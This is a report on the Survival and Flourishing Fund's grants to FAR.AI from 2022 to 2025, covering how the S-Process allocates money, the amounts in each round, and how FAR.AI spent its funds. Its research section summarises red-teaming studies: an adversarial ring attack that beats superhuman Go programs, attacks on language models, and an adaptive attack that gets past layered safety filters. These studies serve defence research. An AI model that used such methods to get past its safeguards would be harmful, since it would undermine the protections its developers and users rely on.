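# Survival and Flourishing Fund grants to FAR.AI, 2022–2025

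## FAR.AI and how the Survival and Flourishing Fund decides

FAR.AI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Between late 2022 and 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which runs grant rounds for wealthy donors, recommended about $5.3 million for FAR.AI over five rounds. About four-fifths was general support that FAR.AI could spend on any part of its work, and the rest was for the shared office it runs. The sums were large in 2023, but in later years they were small compared with those from Open Philanthropy, a much bigger grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving.

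### FAR.AI

Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI in 2022 and is its chief executive. It was first called the Fund for Alignment Research; alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want from it. *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023), the organisation's end-of-year round-up, gives a start date of July 2022 and a full-time staff of 12. FAR.AI's researchers try several approaches to AI safety and expand the promising ones. One approach is adversarial robustness, which is how well an AI system keeps behaving as intended when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. FAR.AI also runs FAR.Labs, a shared office in Berkeley for people and groups working on AI safety, and holds workshops and other events, mostly to draw machine-learning researchers into the field.

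Until it became a charity itself, FAR.AI had a fiscal sponsor, Players Philanthropy Fund, according to FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency*. Under fiscal sponsorship, an established charity accepts and holds donations for a project that lacks charity status and is responsible for how the project spends them, so the project can start work before its own paperwork is finished. FAR.AI incorporated in October 2022 as a 501(c)(3), the US tax category for charities, so anyone tracing its earliest income has to look in the sponsor's accounts as well as its own.

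SFF recommends money to a nonprofit only if it has charity status or a sponsor that does, so each entry in SFF's grant tables lists both an organisation and a "receiving charity", which can differ. In 2024, FAR AI, Inc. was the receiving charity for the Safe AI Forum, which had applied separately. The $5.3 million figure excludes that money.

### SFF and Jaan Tallinn

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) describes itself as a "virtual fund". It collects applications and organises people to evaluate them, and donors then decide what to pay. It began in 2019 with about $2 million from a charity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. That money came from Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype. Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher, set up SFF with Tallinn's support and helped design how it chooses grants.

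Tallinn has been the main funder ever since. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, joined as a second funder in both 2023 rounds, but SFF lists Tallinn alone as the source of every recommendation for FAR.AI from 2022 to 2025. In practice, an "SFF grant" to FAR.AI is a gift from Tallinn on the advice of a panel that SFF convened. Tallinn publishes a statement of priorities to guide the panel, but panel members may support work outside those priorities, and sometimes do.

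### The S-Process, step by step

SFF calls its procedure the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". An organisation starts by filling in a form. For the early 2023 round, which produced FAR.AI's two largest recommendations, SFF set a deadline of 30 January and promised to distribute funds by the end of May, according to its *SFF-2023-H1 Grant Round Application Announcement*. Rounds have since slowed to six to eight months.

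That is a long wait for a small organisation, so an applicant can ask for a speculation grant, which is awarded before the round ends. SFF gives a budget to each of a group of volunteers, called Speculators, and any one of them can approve a grant, in principle within a week of the request. The programme began in 2022 with about 20 volunteers and about $4 million between them, according to SFF's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*. By February 2025 it had about 40 volunteers and $20 million.

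*SFF's Speculation Grants Program* explains that speculation grants are deducted from the amount recommended in the later funding round. If an applicant has already received $Y and the round recommends a total of $Z, the further payment is max(0, $Z − $Y). A speculation grant is therefore normally an advance, and it adds to the total only when it is larger than the recommendation, in which case the applicant keeps the difference. The speculators who approve these grants have a reason to choose carefully, because SFF tops up each speculator's budget according to how highly the next round's evaluators rate the grants that person approved.

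In early 2023, a speculation grant was an optional extra for those who applied a week before the deadline. It has since become the usual way into a round. Only applicants with one are guaranteed a place, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund says over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one. Evaluators can also add applications directly, but rarely do.

Evaluators, whom SFF calls Recommenders, then assess the applications. Six people served in each 2023 round and twelve in 2024 and 2025. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023), each Recommender enters a marginal value function for each application, a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do, depending on how much the applicant already has. The curve starts at the value of the first dollar and falls as the amount grows, reaching zero where that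 Recommender sees no use for more money.

An algorithm then takes the Recommenders in turn, each time assigning some money to the applicant who ranks highest on that person's curves, given everything the applicant has received so far from anyone. It repeats this until the money runs out. This is a simulation, and nobody has paid anything yet. The Recommenders look at the simulated results, vote on which topics most need discussion, discuss them, revise their curves and run the simulation again. They may change their inputs until the end of the last meeting.

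The funder also enters curves, but for Recommenders instead of applicants, showing how much the funder values letting each one direct another dollar. These curves determine how much of the money each Recommender controls. The funder can also adjust the resulting amounts before SFF announces them, and can give money that the process did not endorse. For example, in the second half of 2023 the S-Process recommended $223,000 for Max Tegmark's research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) recorded that Tallinn had already awarded the group $1 million.

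### An invented example

In this example, which uses made-up names and numbers, a funder has $600,000 and lets two Recommenders, Ana and Ben, direct $300,000 each. Three organisations, Alder, Birch and Cedar, have applied. Money moves in steps of $100,000 to keep the arithmetic short, but the real steps are far smaller. The table shows the value that Ana and Ben each put on an applicant's first, second and third $100,000, and the average of the two.

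| Applicant | Ana | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 9, 8, 7 | 0, 0, 0 | 4.5, 4, 3.5 |
| Birch | 1, 0, 0 | 9, 7, 5 | 5, 3.5, 2.5 |
| Cedar | 6, 5, 4 | 6, 5, 4 | 6, 5, 4 |

Ana goes first and gives $100,000 to Alder (9). Ben gives $100,000 to Birch (9). Ana's best remaining option is Alder again (8), and Ben's is Birch again (7). In the last round Ana still prefers Alder (7), while Ben now gets more from Cedar's first $100,000 (6) than from Birch's third (5). Alder ends with $300,000, Birch with $200,000 and Cedar with $100,000.

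Cedar comes last despite having the highest average score at every step, and Alder comes first although Ben thinks it worthless. If the two had pooled their scores and spent the $600,000 in order of the averages, Cedar would have received $300,000, Alder $200,000 and Birch $100,000. SFF intends the kind of outcome reached without pooling. It says the system favours projects that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund", and warns readers not to take the results as the group's average opinion.

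The argument for such a rule is that unusual projects often divide opinion, and most would lose a vote. The drawback is that one person's mistaken enthusiasm can win a project a lot of money, with the discussions and the funder's judgement as the main checks. The funder's weighting of the Recommenders can matter as much as any applicant's merits. If the funder trusted Ben with $500,000 and Ana with only $100,000, Alder would drop to $100,000, Birch would rise to $300,000 and Cedar to $200,000, even if neither Recommender changed any scores.

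The last step is to account for speculation grants. If Alder had already received $100,000 from a Speculator, it would now get the other $200,000. If Cedar had received $150,000, it would keep that and get nothing further.

### Tracks and the synthetic mean Recommender

In 2024, SFF changed the procedure by dividing its twelve Recommenders into three tracks, according to its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). The Main Track had six members and a general remit. The Freedom Track had three members, who looked especially for work that prevents concentrations of authority and uses AI to strengthen human freedom. The Fairness Track had three members, who looked for uses of AI that help people with little power. Applicants could flag their proposals for either specialised track, but Recommenders in all three could fund any eligible application.

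The track labels don't reliably show what the money was for. In 2025 SFF expected the Freedom Track's Recommenders to direct between $2 million and $4 million, but they directed $13.99 million, much of it to applicants who had not flagged freedom. SFF conceded that Recommenders had crossed track boundaries so often that the distinctions meant less. A sum for FAR.AI in the Fairness column shows which panel recommended it, not that FAR.AI had to spend it on fairness.

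The other addition of 2024, the synthetic mean Recommender, partly offsets the tilt towards individual enthusiasm. It is a simulated evaluator whose curves are the equally weighted average of all the other evaluators' curves. It has its own budget, which in the invented example would go first to Cedar. An applicant's total is the sum of what the three tracks and this simulated Recommender assign to it.

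The change was important for FAR.AI, because nearly three-quarters of its 2025 recommendation came from the synthetic mean Recommender. Many people on the panel probably thought moderately well of FAR.AI, since a Recommender who rated it far above everything else would likely have funded it directly. That kind of support would have counted for less under the 2023 rules.

### Matching pledges

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) also introduced matching pledges, which the funder pays only in proportion to what the recipient raises from others by a deadline. The applicant chooses the deadline and a matching rate from 0.25x to 4x. To collect all of a $100,000 pledge, an organisation has to raise $50,000 at 2x or $400,000 at 0.25x.

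The algorithm rewards the harder terms because a pledge that draws in outside money does more good per dollar from the funder's side. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* describes the method. The algorithm first runs the round as if there were no matching. For each applicant, it then divides the expected value of the award plus the outside donations needed to claim it by the value of the award alone. The result is a "leverage multiplier", and the algorithm scales up every Recommender's curve for that applicant by this multiplier before running the round again.

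In the invented example, suppose Cedar had asked for all its money as a pledge at 1x and SFF expected it to claim the whole sum. Its $100,000 was worth 6. Another $100,000 from outside donors would bring the total value to 11, so the multiplier is 11 ÷ 6, or about 1.8, and Cedar's values rise from 6, 5 and 4 to roughly 11, 9.2 and 7.3. In the second run, Cedar is allocated $300,000, Alder $200,000 and Birch $100,000. The pledge moves Cedar from last place to first, but Cedar must find donors before it receives the money.

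In 2025, FAR.AI chose the 0.25x rate, which has the strongest boost and the highest fundraising target, and its entire award beyond the speculation grant was a pledge. Gifts from private foundations and large philanthropists count toward the target, as do small donations, even if the donors have not heard of the pledge. Money from SFF or the round's funder does not count, nor does money that arrives before SFF announces the pledge or after the deadline. SFF pays quarterly after checking the donations, and a recipient that misses its target can still receive a proportionate share. The pledge is not legally binding on the funder.

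### What SFF publishes

After each round, SFF posts a table of recommended amounts, receiving charities, purposes and speculation grants, and since 2024 it has broken the amounts down by track. SFF cautions that some recommendations may never become grants because of practical difficulties. It names only the Recommenders who agree to be named, who were three of the six in early 2023, six of the twelve in 2024 and nine of the twelve in 2025. An asterisk marks any recommendation that a Recommender wished to publicly disown. None of the recommendations for FAR.AI in the rounds from 2023 to 2025 has an asterisk.

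SFF has also begun to publish what applicants would have received from a bigger budget. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists another $250,000 for FAR.AI if the round had been $5 million larger and $610,000 if it had been $15 million larger.

SFF's announcements give no reasons for particular grants, and they omit the Recommenders' curves and the weight that Tallinn gave to each person. Recommenders may release their own inputs if they protect the anonymity of colleagues and the privacy of applicants, but SFF does not require them to. The stated purpose of FAR.AI's grants is "General Support" in every round, narrowed only once, in 2023, to FAR.Labs. SFF never specified a share for adversarial robustness, so any estimate of that share has to come from FAR.AI's own accounts and output.

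## What each round recommended

SFF recommended money for FAR.AI in five general rounds in a row, from the second half of 2022 to 2025. The recommendations total $5,321,000. In the early 2023 round, SFF made two recommendations, one for FAR.AI as a whole and one for its shared office, FAR.Labs.

| Round | Recommended | Speculation grant (included) | Purpose | Whole round | FAR.AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
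| Late 2022 | $524,000 | none | General support | $10 million | 5% |
| Early 2023 | $2,028,000 | $170,000 | General support | $21 million | 10% |
| Early 2023 | $1,063,000 | $380,000 | FAR.Labs | $21 million | 5% |
| Late 2023 | $404,000 | none | General support | $9.2 million | 4% |
| 2024 | $383,000 | $20,000 | General support | $19.0 million | 2% |
| 2025 | $919,000 | $200,000 | General support | $34.3 million | 3% |
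| Total | $5,321,000 | $770,000 | | | |

The 2025 figure includes a matching pledge of $719,000, which FAR.AI could collect only by raising money from other donors. Without the pledge, the total is $4,602,000. Both totals are sums of recommendations, and SFF's lists don't record whether or when each payment arrived.

The speculation grants were advances on the recommendations, so adding the two columns would count $770,000 twice. For FAR.Labs, Speculators had awarded $380,000 before the round recommended $1,063,000, which left $683,000 to pay. None of FAR.AI's speculation grants exceeded the corresponding recommendation, so none raised the total.

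Some of these advances were more useful than others. The $380,000 advance gave FAR.Labs over a third of its eventual award months early, a substantial sum for an office. The $20,000 in 2024 probably served mainly to qualify FAR.AI for the round, since more than thirty of the recommended applicants had a speculation grant of exactly $10,000 or $20,000.

### The peak in early 2023

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) lists FAR.AI's first recommendation under the organization's old name, the Fund for Alignment Research. It was the fifth largest of 28 recommendations. The receiving charity was already FAR AI, Inc., so the money did not have to go through the sponsor that had held FAR.AI's donations for most of that year.

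In the next round, SFF recommended almost six times as much for FAR.AI, a combined $3,091,000. Among applicants, only the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, another AI safety nonprofit, got a larger recommendation, at $3,247,000. Part of FAR.AI's increase came from the size of the round. SFF had expected to distribute about $10 million and distributed $21 million, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. But FAR.AI's share also tripled, from 5% to 15%. This round accounts for almost three-fifths of the money SFF recommended for FAR.AI through 2025.

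SFF's running list of all its recommendations describes both of the early 2023 amounts as "General Support", but its announcement of the round assigns the $1,063,000 to FAR.Labs. Anyone using only the running list would conclude that FAR.AI could spend the whole $3.1 million as it liked.

It is also unclear whether all of this money came from Tallinn. The Future of Life Institute was the round's second funder, and the announcement doesn't divide any recommendation between the two. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's running list names Tallinn as the funder of every early 2023 recommendation it contains. The institute may have given nothing, or the list may omit its contributions. The amounts in the announcement add up to about $20.5 million, close to the stated total of $21 million, so they probably include any money from the institute. Tallinn is the only funder on record for FAR.AI's $3,091,000,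 but this is weaker evidence than for the other rounds.

SFF did publish the split for late 2023. The Future of Life Institute supported four organisations with a total of about $1.5 million, and FAR.AI was not one of them.

### Late 2023 and Lightspeed Grants

SFF's recommendation fell to $404,000 in the second half of 2023, but Lightspeed Grants recommended that FAR.AI receive another $472,577, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) also attributes to Tallinn. Lightspeed ran alongside SFF's round with different evaluators, and Tallinn was its largest funder.

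Lightspeed made its decisions first, and SFF took them into account to avoid giving too much to organisations that had applied to both. SFF's Recommenders and funders aimed at a total for each applicant, so the $404,000 was in effect a top-up. The combined figure of $876,577 is a better measure of FAR.AI's standing that autumn, though it is still far below the $3.1 million from earlier in the year.

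SFF's running list shows $464,000 for FAR.AI in late 2023, while the round's announcement shows $404,000. The difference comes from Lightspeed, which awarded its money in two tranches. FAR.AI's first tranche was $411,600, which leaves $60,977 for the second. Adding that to SFF's $404,000 gives $464,977, or $464,000 when rounded down to the nearest thousand. The same calculation matches the list for other recipients. SecureDNA, a biosecurity group, had $803,000 from SFF and a second Lightspeed tranche of $32,930, and is listed at $835,000. Palisade Research had $164,000 and $206,127, and is listed at $370,000.

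SFF's running list therefore includes second Lightspeed tranches but not first ones. Adding Lightspeed's full $472,577 to the $464,000 on the list would count about $61,000 twice.

Lightspeed also recommended $187,500 for the "Gleave Alignment Summit". SFF's table doesn't give the receiving charity or the purpose, which Lightspeed was to announce later. The money was probably for a FAR.AI event, since the name appears to refer to Adam Gleave and FAR.AI runs similar events, but that isn't enough evidence to count it as FAR.AI's income.

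### The Language Model Safety Fund and the Safe AI Forum

In the first half of 2022, before FAR.AI appeared in any SFF round, SFF recommended $582,000 for the Language Model Safety Fund, including a $340,000 speculation grant. The receiving charity was Players Philanthropy Fund, which was also FAR.AI's sponsor for most of 2022.

It is plausible but unproven that the Language Model Safety Fund was FAR.AI under an earlier name, so this report leaves its $582,000 out of the total. The dates fit, the names are similar, and the Language Model Safety Fund disappears from SFF's list just as the Fund for Alignment Research arrives. Their shared sponsor, Players Philanthropy Fund, is weaker evidence than it looks, because it has received SFF money for many unrelated projects, including a journalism fellowship and a group that studies how to feed people after a global disaster. The Survival and Flourishing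 Fund (2022) names no staff for the Language Model Safety Fund and gives no description beyond "General support". If the link were established, SFF's recommendations would rise to $5,903,000.

In 2024, SFF recommended $580,000 for the Safe AI Forum's general support, with FAR.AI only as the receiving charity. In the same round, it recommended $383,000 for FAR.AI itself. Adding up the recommendations by receiving charity would give FAR.AI a 2024 total of $963,000, two and a half times what SFF recommended for its own work.

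SFF also has an Initiative Committee, which has made grants since 2024 without waiting for applications. In 2024 it gave Tallinn's money to more than twenty recipients, but FAR.AI was not among them.

SFF's own recommendations, both Lightspeed amounts and the Language Model Safety Fund together total about $6.56 million. That is an upper estimate of the support described here, and it depends on two connections that the record neither confirms nor rules out.

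### Which Recommenders directed the money

The table below gives the amount each track directed to FAR.AI and that amount as a share of all the money the track directed in the round.

| Source | 2024 | Share | 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $313,000 | 2.7% | $63,000 | 0.4% |
| Freedom Track | $11,000 | 0.3% | $10,000 | 0.1% |
| Fairness Track | $21,000 | 0.9% | $170,000 | 9.4% |
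| Synthetic mean Recommender | $37,000 | 2.2% | $676,000 | 18.9% |

In 2024, the six people on the Main Track recommended more than four-fifths of FAR.AI's grant money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund doesn't break the figure down by person, so it could reflect strong support from one person or moderate support from several.

In 2025, the Main Track's contribution fell by four-fifths, and most of the money came from the synthetic mean Recommender, a simulated evaluator that averages everyone's curves. FAR.AI received more from it than any other applicant. The Centre for the Governance of AI received the second-largest amount, $431,000.

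The lower Main Track figure is poor evidence that the track's members had lost interest in FAR.AI, because none of the three members SFF named in 2024 is among the four it named in 2025. The algorithm could also have produced a low figure from favourable scores, because each dollar from the synthetic mean Recommender made further funding for FAR.AI seem less urgent to the other Recommenders. A Recommender who thought FAR.AI deserved $700,000 might have directed almost nothing to it because it already had that money.

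The matching pledge also makes the comparison harder, because FAR.AI chose the 0.25x rate, which boosted every Recommender's curve for it. At that rate, FAR.AI must raise four dollars from other sources for each dollar pledged, so the leverage multiplier could be as high as 5, though the downward slope of the curves would normally keep it lower. SFF does not publish the multipliers. Some of the rise from $383,000 to $919,000 may therefore come from the matching pledge, and some from the round being 80% larger.

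The matching rate can't fully explain the synthetic mean Recommender's support, though. Four applicants with pledges chose the same terms: FAR.AI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Effective Institutions Project and Lightcone Infrastructure. The Effective Institutions Project received nothing from the synthetic mean Recommender, and Lightcone received only $40,000.

The Freedom Track offers the only fairly clean comparison between years, because two of its three members, Nell Watson and Zvi Mowshowitz, served in both 2024 and 2025. The track directed about four times as much money in 2025 as in 2024, but its contribution to FAR.AI stayed at about $10,000. Its Recommenders evidently preferred other uses for the extra money.

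### What a larger budget would have brought

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024) estimates that FAR.AI would have received another $110,000 if the budget had been $5 million larger, or another $260,000 if it had been $10 million larger. SFF made these estimates by rerunning the simulation with more money and the same curves the Recommenders had already entered.

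FAR.AI would have received 2.2% of the first extra $5 million and 3% of the next $5 million, compared with 2% of the actual round. This rising share suggests that the panel did not think $383,000 had met FAR.AI's needs. The corresponding estimates for 2025 imply that it would have received 5% of an extra $5 million, compared with under 3% of the actual round.

These are modest sums, and SFF rounds them to the nearest $10,000. They also depend on parts of the curves that didn't affect the actual awards, so Recommenders had less reason to draw those parts carefully. The estimates suggest only that FAR.AI was still some way from the point where the panel saw no use for more money.

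### The 2025 matching pledge

FAR.AI's 2025 recommendation had two parts, a standard grant of $200,000 and a pledge of up to $719,000. FAR.AI had already been promised a $200,000 speculation grant, which used up the standard grant, so the round added no new unconditional money. In that sense 2025 was a leaner year than 2024, when the whole $383,000 was unconditional.

Under the pledge, Tallinn would give FAR.AI $0.25 for every dollar it raised from others by 30 September 2026. To collect the full $719,000, FAR.AI had to raise $2,876,000, for a total of $3,595,000 including the match.

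FAR.AI chose the latest of the four available deadlines. SFF expected to announce the pledges by the end of September 2025, which left FAR.AI about a year to raise the money, or an average of roughly $240,000 a month. SFF does not process quarterly claims for less than $10,000 in matching funds, so at this matching rate FAR.AI needs at least $40,000 of eligible donations in a quarter to make a claim.

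The Survival and Flourishing Fund's rules made this target easier to meet for an organisation with large institutional donors. A donation counts even if the donor promised it before the pledge existed, as long as the money arrives within the matching period. If a donor commits to several years of support, only the instalments that arrive in that period count. One big foundation grant could therefore have met the whole target without any new fundraising.

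Two restrictions could matter for FAR.AI. Money from Tallinn is ineligible, even when it comes through another organisation he funds. An applicant can also exclude particular donors in advance, such as a regular large supporter, so that the pledge encourages new people to give. SFF does not publish these exclusions. Whether a grant from Open Philanthropy would have counted depends on which donors FAR.AI excluded on its application.

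The deadline has passed, and SFF has not published how much FAR.AI claimed. SFF's running list, which it has updated with results from 2026, still shows the $719,000 as a pledge. If every other recommendation was paid, FAR.AI received between $4,602,000 and $5,321,000 from the five rounds.

### The 2026 round

SFF has since recommended more money for FAR.AI in its 2026 Main Round, in which Dustin Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second major funder. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook, and his fortune is the main source of money for Coefficient Giving. SFF expects to distribute $63.64 million from the round, more than twice the top of its original estimate.

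FAR.AI's share is $875,000, again for general support. Of that, $771,000 is from Moskovitz and $7,000 is from Tallinn outright. Another $97,000 from Tallinn is marked with the symbol that SFF used for matching pledges in 2025. Even if FAR.AI receives all of Tallinn's money, his contribution to it will be the smallest of any SFF round in which it has taken part.

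## What FAR.AI spent its money on

Nobody can trace general support to a particular project, because it mixes with the recipient's other funds. The only SFF recommendation for FAR.AI with a named use was $1,063,000 for FAR.Labs in early 2023. Even that grant may have indirectly helped other work, if FAR.AI would otherwise have paid for the office from its general funds.

FAR.AI's tax filings show how it spent its money overall. It may have spent SFF's general support differently, because some other donors restricted their gifts to particular activities, leaving FAR.AI free to use SFF's money elsewhere.

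### Spending by programme

US charities report their finances each year on a tax return called Form 990. As of August 2026, *We are committed to transparency* offered FAR.AI's returns for 2022, 2023 and 2024, but not 2025. The breakdown below is from the 2024 return, as republished by Siviq, a website of data from nonprofits' tax filings.

| Use | 2024 spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI's research | $2,956,925 | 34% |
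| Events and workshops | $1,957,949 | 23% |
| Research grants to others | $1,460,000 | 17% |
| FAR.Labs | $1,142,509 | 13% |
| Management and administration | $1,085,613 | 13% |
| Total | $8,602,996 | 100% |

The return doesn't list spending on adversarial robustness separately from other research. FAR.AI's own research programme made up 34% of total spending, or 51% including research grants to outsiders, so at most 51% went to robustness.

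Computing was probably a large part of research spending. FAR.AI spent $1.93 million on information technology in 2024, compared with $2.26 million on all salaries and benefits. The return doesn't break the technology spending down by programme, but the office and workshops probably didn't need that much. FAR.AI also runs a computing cluster, which it shares with partner organisations.

The $1.46 million in grants went to Europe for "research studies", but the return doesn't name the recipient. *Programs*, FAR.AI's description of its support for other researchers, lists four current grants without amounts, and the only European recipient is Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich. Tramèr's project covers several kinds of attack on AI systems, including corrupted training data and instructions hidden in the material a model reads. If this was the 2024 grant, the money went to robustness research outside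 FAR.AI. Coefficient Giving funds the grant programme, so SFF's money was probably not needed for it.

The 2024 total also includes some work that FAR.AI hosted for others. One of its best-paid employees that year directed a project that FAR.AI fiscally sponsored.

Spending was much lower in earlier years. In 2023 it came to $2,800,898, including $932,868 for pay and benefits and $45,000 for grants. Siviq breaks down that year's figures by type of cost instead of by programme. Kindora, a company that matches nonprofits with funders, gives the programme share of 2023 spending as "7713%" on its page *FAR AI INC*, presumably a misprint for 77.13%. The 2024 share was 87%.

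Staffing gives some idea of how FAR.AI divided its spending in 2023. *What's New at FAR.AI* reports the equivalent of 11.5 full-time employees that December: five technical staff, three in operations, 1.5 in communications, the chief executive and the chief operating officer. Research therefore took a little under half of the staff, not counting any of the managers' time.

The new charity took in $1,507,686 between incorporating in October 2022 and the end of that year, when it had net assets of $1,493,682. This implies that it spent about $14,000, excluding anything its former sponsor spent on the project earlier in the year.

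In early 2023, SFF recommended $3,091,000 for FAR.AI, more than FAR.AI spent that entire year. FAR.AI ended 2023 with net assets of $6.77 million. Some of SFF's largest awards may therefore have paid for work in 2024 or later.

### Adversarial robustness

In 2023, FAR.AI planned to study whether AI systems become more robust as they grow, and whether systems that outperform people will still have the kinds of weakness seen in today's models. The second question matters because a system can be excellent on average and still fail badly when someone looks for its weak points.

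The board game Go is a clean test because programs such as KataGo play far better than any human, the rules are fixed, and there is no dispute about who won. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave, Tseng and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo rather than to play Go well. KataGo stayed fixed during training, and the opponent could use its neural network to predict KataGo's moves.

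The trained opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not respond to the threat until it was too late to save the stones. The method also worked against other strong Go programs, and people could learn it. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program on a public server.

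An earlier attack, from 2022, tricked KataGo into ending the game too soon. Go players fairly objected that it won only under a computer Go scoring rule, which counts stones that human players would agree were dead. The researchers replied that KataGo had been set to play by that rule. The ring attack answered the objection better, because it captures the stones outright and so also wins under ordinary human rules.

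*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), by Tseng, McLean, Pelrine and colleagues, tested three defences against the attack. The first, which KataGo's developers had already begun, was to train KataGo on positions that illustrated the attack. The second was to train an attacker and a defender in repeated rounds, each against the other's latest version. The third was to build a Go program on a different type of neural network. The researchers then trained new attackers against each defended program. These attackers won 91%, 81% and 78% of games respectively, mostly with variations on the same ring attack.

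Some of the defences stopped the attacks they had been trained on but failed to generalise to new versions of the same idea, which a human player would probably recognise after a few losses. This is discouraging for more general systems, because Go ought to be an easy case for a defender, since the game is narrow and the programs are so strong. But the attackers had a great deal of access to a fixed target. A company that limits access to its model, watches for suspicious use and updates its defences would be harder to attack.

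Outside experts took the results seriously. Matthew Hutson reported in *Nature* (2024) that David Wu, who created KataGo, regards strong Go programs as superhuman on average but not in the worst case. In the same article, Stephen Casper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology called the follow-up study some of the strongest evidence yet that it is hard to make advanced models behave reliably. Casper later wrote a paper with FAR.AI's researchers and spoke at its workshops, so he is not a wholly detached judge. Wu's view carries more weight because he had no obvious reason to exaggerate a flaw in his own program.

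*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) directly studied how a language model's size affects its resistance to attack. The researchers attacked models with anywhere from millions to more than ten billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Most of the tests were classification tasks such as spotting spam, where a successful attack makes the model give the wrong label.

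Without special training, larger models were not consistently harder to fool. When the researchers trained the models on examples of attacks, larger models learned from fewer examples, but each example took more computing power to process, so they needed more computing power overall for the same gain. Attackers also did steadily better as they used more computing power, and for every model in the study, strengthening the attack took less computing power than strengthening the defence. Defenders of much larger models might eventually gain the advantage if these trends continue, but that is an extrapolation, and most of the evidence comes from tasks far simpler than those people now give to AI.

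FAR.AI has also tested the layers of protection that companies put around a model. In *STACK* (2025), McKenzie, Hollinsworth, Tseng and colleagues built a system with one filter for users' requests and another for the model's answers. It blocked every conventional attack they tried on a set of clearly harmful requests. An attack designed for the layered system succeeded on 71% of those requests, and on 33% when it was developed on a similar system without access to the target. Layers of protection therefore help, but blocking existing attacks is weak evidence of how a system will fare against an attacker who adapts to it.

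### Value alignment and model evaluation

FAR.AI had two other research areas in 2023. One was value alignment, which for FAR.AI meant finding better ways for people to tell an AI system what they want. People usually do this by choosing the answer they prefer from a pair, but their choice conveys very little about what was wrong with the other one.

*Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) tested written comments instead. People explained what was wrong with programs a model had written, and a second model used the comments to correct them. The researchers then trained the first model on the corrected programs. On a standard set of basic programming problems, the share that the first model solved on its first attempt rose by ten percentage points.

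The other area was model evaluation, which *2023 Alignment Research Updates* (2023) divides into behavioural tests and interpretability, the attempt to understand a model's inner workings. FAR.AI considered behavioural tests easier to use but less powerful, and worked on both. In one behavioural project, McKenzie, Lyzhov, Pieler and colleagues (2023) ran a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, and described 11 such tasks in *Inverse Scaling*. FAR.AI's interpretability work included "codebook features", a way of rebuilding a network's internal signals from a limited set of codes that people can examine one at a time.

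Publications are a second, rougher measure of how much of FAR.AI's research concerned robustness. FAR.AI counted 13 papers across its three areas by December 2023, and another 12 in 2024. The 2023 overview gives four lines of work as examples, of which FAR.AI classed one as robustness (Go), one as value alignment (language feedback) and two as evaluation (inverse scaling and codebook features). These examples suggest that robustness was one part of a varied programme, but FAR.AI chose them, and four are too few to estimate a percentage.

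Robustness seems to have become more prominent since then. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, FAR.AI later described its record as including adversarial robustness, interpretability and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its flaws), but no longer listed value alignment. It also said its research had influenced safety practices at major AI labs. The change to KataGo's training is a clear case of a developer responding to FAR.AI's work, though KataGo is an open-source Go program, not a major lab's product.

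Paper counts probably understate FAR.AI's red-teaming work, because confidentiality agreements often prevent it from discussing its tests of unreleased models. FAR.AI red-teamed leading AI systems in 2024, and it charges for some of this testing. To protect its independence, it limits income from for-profit AI developers to 10% of its annual revenue and keeps the right to comment on publicly available models.

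### FAR.Labs

FAR.Labs opened in downtown Berkeley in March 2023 and had about 40 members by the end of that year. Besides FAR.AI's staff, they included AI Impacts, which studies the likely course of AI development, and MATS, a training programme for new AI safety researchers. Members get desks, meeting rooms and daily meals, and the office hosts a weekly seminar.

SFF's $1,063,000 would have kept FAR.Labs open for about eleven months at the office's 2024 cost. The office had 40 to 50 members that year, so it cost roughly $25,000 per member. Visitors can stay free for up to four weeks, and FAR.AI says it prices longer memberships to cover operating costs. But fees can't have covered the full cost in 2024, because FAR.AI's earned income from all its activities was $429,091, less than two-fifths of what it spent on FAR.Labs.

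Subsidising an office is meant to help small groups learn from each other and make it easier for new ones to start. FAR.Labs has a residency for new teams with that aim. The office's steady membership suggests that people find it useful, but doesn't show how much of their work would have happened anyway. A fair test would track groups that worked there and compare them with similar groups elsewhere, but FAR.AI has not reported one.

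### The Alignment Workshops

FAR.AI's main events are the Alignment Workshops, where researchers from companies, universities and governments present work on AI safety. It often holds them just before a big machine-learning conference, when many of the people it wants to reach are already in town. The table gives FAR.AI's own attendance figures for four of the workshops.

| Workshop | Date | Attendance |
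|---|---|---|
| New Orleans | December 2023 | over 140 |
| Bay Area | October 2024 | 160 |
| Singapore | April 2025 | over 150 |
| San Diego | December 2025 | over 300 |

Gleave (2025) said in *AI in 2025* that the San Diego workshop was the largest yet and that the first was held about two and a half years earlier. FAR.AI then announced a London workshop for 2 and 3 March 2026.

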